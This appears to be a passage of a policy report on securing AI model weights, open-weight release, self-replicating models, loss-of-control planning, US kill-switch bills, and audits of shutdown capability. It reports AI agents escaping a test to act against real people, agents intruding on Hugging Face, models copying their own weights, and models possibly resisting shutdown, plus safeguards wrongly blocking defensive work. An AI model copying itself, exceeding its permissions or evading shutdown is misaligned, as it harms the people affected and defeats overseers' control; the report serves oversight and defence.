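The most recent case is a theft from Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) gives the timeline. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. In its first statement, the company reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October, attackers exploited a security incident at one of Fireworks' cloud providers to get into the company's development machines. On 10 November, Fireworks disclosed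 that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights.

An incomplete set of weights may be useless, but if a customer's model was derived from a public one, a thief might be able to fill some gaps from the original. The customers also did not learn that weights were involved until five weeks after the first discovery. A developer who gives weights to a hosting company should therefore require the company to report any intrusion early, even before it knows what the intruders took.

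### The case for open release

A model that nobody can recall also can't be taken away from its users. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days in June 2026 because of a government order. A business running Mistral Large 4 on its own servers could keep using it through a dispute like that, and wouldn't have to switch models when the developer retired it.

Open weights also let defenders use a model for work its developer might block. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, it tried to use closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to help with reverse engineering. Their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

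More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a similar argument in a letter that July. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Some signatories benefit commercially from open models, including NVIDIA, which sells chips that run them.

### The case against

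Attackers can modify open-weight models as freely as other users can. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on these models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. Users can retrain the model or alter the parts that produce refusals.

The developer also can't see what people do with the model. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no requests to examine and no accounts to ban. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), points out that this lack of visibility also makes it harder to notice a model escaping human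 control.

The danger an open release adds depends on what people can already download. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on cybersecurity tasks and found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

A developer whose model is no better than existing open ones adds little danger by releasing its weights. Releasing the most capable model is more serious, because attackers would get it without safeguards several months sooner, and defenders would have less time to fix the software flaws it can find. One compromise is to offer the model as a hosted service first, watch for misuse, and publish the weights once open models have caught up. The delay helps if defenders can use it to fix software, but it helps much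 less with biological weapons, where a few more months may not produce any defence.

### Models that copy themselves

AISI has reported that models' success rate on the individual tasks involved in copying themselves rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, although it judged at the time that they were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

A more recent test by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, covered the whole process. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that some models, when instructed to, copied their weights and harness to another computer in a controlled network. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that the world is approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, an outside security expert, thought the test was probably the first of its kind to succeed, but noted that the researchers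 had deliberately put weaknesses in the network. He expected a monitored company network to be much harder, partly because moving 100 GB to each new machine would be conspicuous, and the model in our example is ten times that size.

In October 2026, Anthropic also warned that models may soon self-replicate (*Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, Otago Daily Times). *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026* (Ganglani, 2026) describes the concern as models copying themselves onto small devices without a data centre. Only a model small enough to run on such devices could do this, so the concern is more realistic for a 2 GB derivative than for the full 1.05 TB model.

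According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving AISI's research systems on 28 July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, agents had gone outside the test and acted without permission against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The test conditions were deliberately permissive, with internet access and some safety filters off, so the result doesn't show how often agents would do this in normal use.

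A model that copied itself would still need somewhere to run. Renting the GPUs for one replica of our example costs about $16 an hour, so the copy would have to earn money, steal it or use someone else's machines. Criminals already use stolen computing. 林 cites research by Google and its security company Mandiant on the resale of stolen access to AI models, which can cost a victim up to $100,000 a day.

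### What websites and cloud providers can do

When weights appear in public, the developer should contact the large hosting sites immediately, because removal is most useful in the first hours, before many people have a copy. The developer can also give the sites fingerprints of its files so that they can automatically block uploads of exact copies.

Even a very successful campaign to get people to delete a model leaves copies behind. If 1,000 people have downloaded it and the developer persuades 99% of them to delete it, ten people still have copies, and any of them can upload the model again.

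Cloud providers have more power because most people who want to run a 1.05 TB model will rent the GPUs. A provider can close the customer's account and stop the machines within minutes. But it first has to identify the customer, which is hard because an order for eight GPUs is ordinary, and a customer who uses confidential computing can hide the weights from the provider as effectively as our developer does.

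If the customer offers the model to the public, the developer can identify it from its answers to test prompts and give the provider the results. For a private copy, investigators would have to rely on payment records, known stolen accounts or network logs showing where the weights went. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments improve information sharing, including tracking computing resources, which could help investigators connect this evidence.

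A provider in another country may ignore the request, and someone who owns enough GPUs doesn't need a provider at all.

### How much hardware a copy needs

The table shows the fewest GPUs that could hold our example model's weights at the sizes given earlier. Running the model takes some extra memory for the text it is working on.

| Version | Size | Data-centre GPUs with 141 GB | Data-centre GPUs with 80 GB | Gaming GPUs with 24 GB |
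|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.05 TB | 8 | 14 | 44 |
| 4-bit | 610 GB | 5 | 8 | 26 |
| Heavily compressed | 233 GB | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Derivative with 4 billion parameters | 2 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Few people own the equipment needed to run the full model, though a small business could afford two data-centre GPUs, and a determined hobbyist ten gaming cards. A 2 GB derivative runs on an ordinary laptop. The smaller versions may be less capable, but copies of them are much harder to track down.

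In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, examined AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. A security module on the chip would check the licence, which the owner would have to renew regularly. If the authorities learned that certain chips were running a stolen model, they could refuse the next renewal. With 30-day licences, the copy would stop running within a month, even if nobody could reach the building where the chips were kept.

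This works only for chips that have the module. Chips already in use don't have it, and they can keep running for years. The licence also applies to the chip, whatever model it runs, so the authorities would still have to find out which chips hold the copy. Whoever controls the licences could also switch off law-abiding users' chips, by mistake or under political pressure.

Someone willing to accept slow output may not even need AI chips. Our example model uses about 50 billion parameters for each token, so at 8 bits per parameter a computer has to read about 50 GB from memory per token. An ordinary server with 1.5 TB of main memory can hold the whole model. If that memory delivers 400 GB a second, the server can produce at most 8 tokens a second. If the model were compressed to 233 GB, the server would have to read only about 11 GB per token, and the limit would rise to 36 tokens a second.

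Those speeds are enough for one person asking questions but far too slow for a large group of agents. By comparison, each of our developer's replicas produces 10,000 tokens a second for its many users. Licensed chips could therefore limit how much work a stolen model does, even if they couldn't stop every copy. They would be better at stopping someone from training a new model, because the training run in our example used 475 times as many GPUs as one replica.

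### Extreme options against a widespread AI

If an AI had spread around the world and threatened large numbers of people, governments might consider much more destructive measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and finds severe limits in all of them.

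**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion in space produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse's electric field would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire, which could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, and many data centres are in well-shielded buildings. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

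A single explosion would also affect too small an area. The field would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, and the atmosphere would need time to recover between them. The pulses could wreck the power and communications that people need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack and retaliate.

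One way to shut down the internet is to have the largest network companies withdraw the routes that tell data where to go. Nearly all of these companies would have to act together, and many are outside the United States. Another way is to shut down the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. This might be more practical, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the servers are American. But other computers store copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

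Governments could instead try to disconnect the internet's physical links. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. None of these shutdowns would delete a copy or stop one already running on a local machine. They could only slow the spread of copies and make it harder for them to work together, while also disrupting hospitals, banks and the people trying to respond.

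**Counter-AI.** Vermeer considers two kinds of software for fighting a rogue AI. One would spread between computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. The other would search for the rogue AI and remove it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are still speculative. Software independent enough to defeat a capable AI might itself escape control, while strict limits might make it too weak. Its operators could give it whole data centres, which would be an advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal its computing power.

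The paper leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer suggests these would work better than a pulse when responders know where the AI is running. This is a reason to improve the tracking of large GPU clusters before an emergency, since copies as large as our example would need them. Better tracking would help much less in finding a compressed version on a few gaming cards.

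### Planning for loss of control

Several groups have proposed plans for responding to an AI that nobody controls. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases where an AI deliberately resists people from accidents, such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for anyone to intervene. Under this plan, people would increase the pressure on a resisting AI in steps. Automatic circuit breakers would interrupt the systems involved in an accident, like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly.

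| Severity | AI that resists control | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, counter-AI | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human approval |
| Class 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks |
| Class 2 | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries |

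Circuit breakers are the easiest part to build now because they are cheap and quick to reset. The Class 2 measures are much harder to plan for, since losing electricity could kill people who depend on medical equipment. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends strengthening food, medicine and power supplies in advance. Leaders would be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they knew the country could survive it.

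They would also need to agree on when to act. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need. Officials who wrongly blamed another country could start a conflict while the agents kept running.

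Containing the AI would not be enough if a copy survived. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again once people restored the networks. A copy of our example on a pocket-sized drive uses no electricity and sends no data, so monitoring wouldn't find it until a person or a program loaded it. Responders would probably have to restore networks and computing one region at a time, and remain able to disconnect each region again.

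## Legal shutdown duties and how to test them

Most developers have been free to decide whether and how they can stop their models. Since 2024, lawmakers in California and Washington have tried to require that ability by law. Their bills distinguish running a model from storing its weights, so a developer could fully obey a shutdown order and still keep every copy of the weights.

### What California meant by a full shutdown

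SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines this as stopping a covered model's training, the model itself if the developer controls it, and all derivatives the developer controls.

The bill counted unmodified copies and copies combined with other software as derivatives, so a full shutdown would have included ordinary replicas and hosted agents as well as fine-tuned versions. It would not have included copies that other people had downloaded or stolen, because the developer no longer controlled them. The definitions don't specify what "controlled" means. This would have mattered for a replica at a customer's site, which the developer may be unable to stop before its next restart.

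Under the bill, a full shutdown meant ending a model's "operation". The developer could have kept the weights, since stored weights aren't operating. Other provisions required developers to protect stored weights against unauthorised access and counted the theft or escape of weights as a safety incident, which developers would have had to report within 72 hours.

Before it began training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut the model down and a written description of the conditions under which it would do so. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

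SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, so our $13 million example would have been exempt. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. An earlier draft would have made large developers disclose whether they could promptly shut down the model copies they owned and controlled, but the final law left this out. It requires them to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and how they protect unreleased weights. A developer can comply without being able to shut anything down, as long as it describes its response accurately.

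### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference
- end users' access
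- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk
- "shut down" the technology

The bill doesn't define "shut down". Because it lists stopping inference and ending access separately, shutting down presumably means something more, such as blocking the model store so that no replica can restart. It can't mean deletion, because a company that receives an emergency order must preserve the weights.

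The text also doesn't mention training. A ban on inference would interrupt reinforcement learning, but a company could argue that it may still train on text. SB 1047's definition was clearer about this.

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model, so companies might have to build the capability before seeing those standards.

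The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would then have to preserve the weights and telemetry (operating records), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would verify compliance through audits, telemetry, on-site inspections or other forensic work. The bill's only deadline for the company is "as soon as practicable", so a company that took four days to find its last running copy could argue that nothing faster was practicable.

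Logs can disappear between an incident and an order, because the special duty to preserve them begins only with the order. A company would have up to 15 days to report an incident. SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would have considerably reduced the risk of losing logs.

Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so each day of delay in an emergency could cost it about two weeks' revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day and might lose less by paying the penalty than by closing its service. The government could also ask a court to order compliance, and a court order would be harder to treat as a business expense.

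### Which incidents would count

The bipartisan bill's emergency power covers unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of economic damage. It also covers several events that needn't harm anyone, including interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model hiding its actions from monitoring, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* leaves out these events when it describes the power as applying when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm.

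The bill lists a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as an example of loss of control. A model can't normally read the weights in its replica's memory, but if it broke into the model store, the government could act before it had copied anything. To prove unauthorised access, investigators would need a log of who read the weights and a record of who had permission.

The definition of loss of control is so broad that, taken literally, it could include a shopping agent that buys the wrong product, because the operator didn't intend that goal. A shutdown would be hard to justify in such a case because the government's response would have to be proportionate, but companies would still have to work out which of many small failures to report.

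The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This makes sense for experiments in which researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. But it also makes it unclear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which the sponsors cite to support the bill and which began in a cybersecurity test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could answer that the test was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to events inside the test environment.

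The sponsors' other example doesn't fit well either. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the export order to be about a way for users to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The bill's list of covered incidents doesn't include misuse by people, so the government would have to argue that a model obeying a malicious user was pursuing an unintended goal.

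### Other proposals and rules

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler mandate in the AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and would let the company decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance the bill, and Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. One objection blocks only this fast route, so the Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* therefore overstated the result when it reported that Paul had "officially killed" the attempt.

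The Frontier Act, introduced in the House in July, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This could include stopping a training run, which the AI Kill Switch Act might not allow.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to act when a model's risks become unacceptable, if necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission request these steps. The terms "withdraw" and "recall" come from product safety law. They fit a hosted model fairly well, because the provider can close the service, but they fit downloaded weights badly, because someone who returns a file can keep a copy.

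| Legal text | What it would stop | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Training, and the models and derivatives the developer controls | The developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Nothing directly | The developer | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Inference, access and the model | The developer or the secretary of homeland security | Introduced in July 2026, with no vote by mid-September |
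| AI Emergency Button Act | Advanced models sold in the United States | The developer | Blocked from fast-track passage in September 2026 |
| Frontier Act | A company's AI development | The secretary of commerce | Introduced in July 2026, with no vote by mid-September |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | Supply of the model in the EU | The provider, or the Commission by request | Code open to signature since 2025 |

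Lieu said in an August interview that Congress needed to pass his bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Members of both parties told the Associated Press in September that no AI bill would advance, according to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

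### Objections to a mandatory kill switch

Paul's main objection was scope. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids most of this problem by exempting non-commercial use and covering only companies with $500 million in revenue from systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. But a company that earns enough from a product containing a model is covered even if it didn't train the model, and this could include a very successful maker of medical software. Such a company could meet the shutdown duty fairly easily by cutting its product's link to the model, though doctors would still need another way to check prescriptions.

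The thresholds also leave out models that might be dangerous. Our example cost too little to train, unless the government counts research as part of what it took to "develop" the model. If the final run was only 9.6% of research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, the total cost would be about $135 million. A company that only publishes weights might also be exempt, because the bill covers models offered through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and it's unclear whether a download qualifies. The secretary could adjust the definitions every year to keep up with cheaper training, but could also use this power to extend the law to companies that Congress meant to exclude.

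A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the bill wouldn't give officials access to developers' servers or create a universal switch, and that their orders would have to be proportionate. These limits would prevent officials from shutting down a model secretly or by accident, but they wouldn't do much against a bad order that the company has to obey. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary who issued the order to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. A federal appeals court could then review it, with no deadline for a ruling.

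The bill also sets no expiry date for orders. It would help if they ended automatically after, say, 14 days and could be renewed only if the secretary gave a court new reasons. The government could still act immediately in an emergency, and a company wouldn't have to stay closed just because nobody had reviewed its case.

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about disruption for companies that depend on these models. To address this, the bill would make Homeland Security consider requiring measures short of a shutdown, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. However, an earlier version may have the same fault, especially if both versions came from the same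 training run.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises a different problem: a capable model might resist shutdown by disabling the switch, hiding its motives or copying itself elsewhere. A law can't enable a developer to stop a copy on someone else's computer, but it could require developers to build the stop mechanism before they need it and keep it out of the model's reach.

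Supporters also argue that the duty would be good for business. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who can't. If so, many developers would build the switch without a law. But customers can't easily tell whether a switch works, and the people harmed by a runaway agent may not be customers. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

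### An audit of the whole arrangement

The AI Kill Switch Act would have the government verify a shutdown after ordering one, but it doesn't require companies to practise shutdowns. Without practice, a developer might learn during an emergency that a partner cloud's on-call engineer has no permission to stop the model. The developer can find such problems earlier by letting an outside auditor run six tests.

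| Test | Result that passes | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the list of copies with other records | Every listed copy is in its place, and every large file and transfer has an explanation | Whether someone copied the weights to a drive, or before the records began |
| Destroy ten replicas | Ten working replacements within five minutes, with no saved conversation lost and no action repeated | How the service would recover if all 100 failed |
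| Stop the production model | The last token comes within the agreed time at every site, and no more follow for 24 hours | Whether a model that resisted would stop as quickly |
| Restart the model from ordinary accounts | Every attempt fails and sets off an alert | Whether an attacker with special access or an unknown flaw could succeed |
| Restore the off-site backup | The fingerprint is correct and the model's answers match its saved ones | Whether the other backups work, or whether this one will in ten years |
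| Look for marked requests in the logs | Every request is there, and administrators can't delete any | Whether important events went unlogged |

The auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights. The developer's staff can carry out the steps while the auditor watches and receives the measurements. These should preferably come straight from the systems and partner companies that produced them, because a dishonest developer could easily edit a spreadsheet before handing it over.

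### Checking the list of copies

The auditor compares the inventory with records that other systems already keep. The storage system lists large files, the key service records which machines received a decryption key, network equipment counts large transfers, and cloud providers' bills show which GPUs the developer rented. A machine that received the key but doesn't appear in the inventory is probably an unlisted replica.

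The auditor has to compare the inventory with the other records in both directions. Looking for each inventory entry in the records reveals missing copies, such as a deleted backup, while looking for each recorded copy in the inventory reveals unlisted copies, which are usually the greater danger during a shutdown. The auditor should add up file sizes for each folder and account, because a search for files over 100 GB would miss a model saved in 200 pieces of about 5 GB.

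To measure how well the developer's team searches, the auditor can hide decoys, which are files of random numbers with the size and format of real weights. If the team finds all n decoys, the lowest detection rate that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence is:

lowest plausible rate = 0.05^(1/n)

A team that finds all ten decoys has shown only that it finds at least 74% of such files. It would have to find 59 out of 59 to demonstrate 95%, and 299 out of 299 to demonstrate the 99% that the earlier deletion example assumed. Few developers would hide 299 terabyte-sized files, so most shouldn't claim to find 99% of copies. Real copies may also be harder to find than decoys if someone has hidden them on purpose.

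### Stopping and rebuilding

The test on replicas should be unannounced and run at a quiet time of day, because when ten of the 100 disappear, each of the others takes on 11% more work. The auditor measures how long it takes until ten replacements answer requests, then checks whether the old replicas' credentials still work and whether their servers still have readable weights on disk.

Replacing ten replicas quickly doesn't show that 100 could be replaced as quickly. If the model store can send 245 GB a second, ten replicas can load 1.05 TB each in 43 seconds, but 100 would need more than seven minutes. The developer can test a full restart after stopping the production model.

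To test the production stop, the auditor gives a mock alert to whoever is on call and starts a timer. The auditor records when that person decides to stop the model and when the last token leaves each site, including partner clouds and the research cluster. The last-token times come from network equipment that the replicas can't alter.

The slowest site determines the result of a shutdown test, and an average across sites would hide its delay. Suppose the developer's own replicas stop in 40 seconds and one partner's in six minutes, but a second partner needs three hours to find someone with permission to stop its replicas. If that partner runs ten replicas, they produce about a billion tokens in those three hours.

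Since the bill sets no time limit, the developer and auditor have to agree on one beforehand. Five minutes for the developer's own servers and 15 for partners would be demanding but realistic for a service like our example. Even a shutdown that fast would be too late to prevent some harms, such as the theft of Hugging Face's confidential settings.

The auditor should keep watching for 24 hours, since an autoscaler or a scheduled job could start the model again overnight. The auditor should also look for scripts and rented servers that agents have left running, because these produce no tokens.

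Stopping a live service for a drill disrupts customers. A developer can avoid much of this disruption by running the full drill on an old model on the day it retires, when the model has to stop anyway. For current models, it can move customers to another version and stop one region at a time. One successful drill could be luck, and even 12 monthly drills without a failure show only that a stop works at least 78% of the time, by the same formula as for the decoys.

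### Restarting and restoring

While the model is off, testers try to bring it back using the accounts of an ordinary researcher, an operator and a partner's technician. They raise the declared number of replicas, load the weights file directly, wake a sleeping instance and start a research job from an old checkpoint. They should do this on an isolated network, in case an attempt succeeds. A single success fails the test, because a real intruder would need only one. Afterwards, the two people authorized to restart the model do so, and the auditor records how long it takes.

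To test the off-site backup, staff have to rebuild the decryption key as they would after a disaster, with three of the five people who hold its parts. They may find that two holders have left the company and a third can't remember where their part is, which leaves too few to rebuild the key. Staff then load the weights on an isolated replica. They use the fingerprint to check whether the file has changed, and a set of fixed prompts to check whether the model still works. Rounding may slightly change the answers, so it's better to compare the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. For a saved training state, staff can also resume training for a few steps and check that the loss continues from its earlier level.

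This test matters for the bill's duty to preserve weights after an emergency order, because investigators can't use an encrypted file without its key. The test also creates another readable copy, which staff have to remove and record in the inventory.

To check the logs, the auditor sends 1,000 requests with unique codes before and during the other tests. Some go to replicas that are about to be destroyed, because entries from a replica's last few seconds are the most likely to be missing. An administrator then tries to delete one of the coded entries. The auditor should also compare the total number of log entries with the network equipment's count of requests, since someone who knew the codes could make sure that the coded entries survived.

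A passing shutdown test result can go out of date quickly. If our developer adds a partner cloud, replaces its orchestrator or opens a new endpoint the week after an audit, the measured shutdown time no longer covers the whole service. The developer should repeat the relevant tests after each such change and the full set at least once a year.
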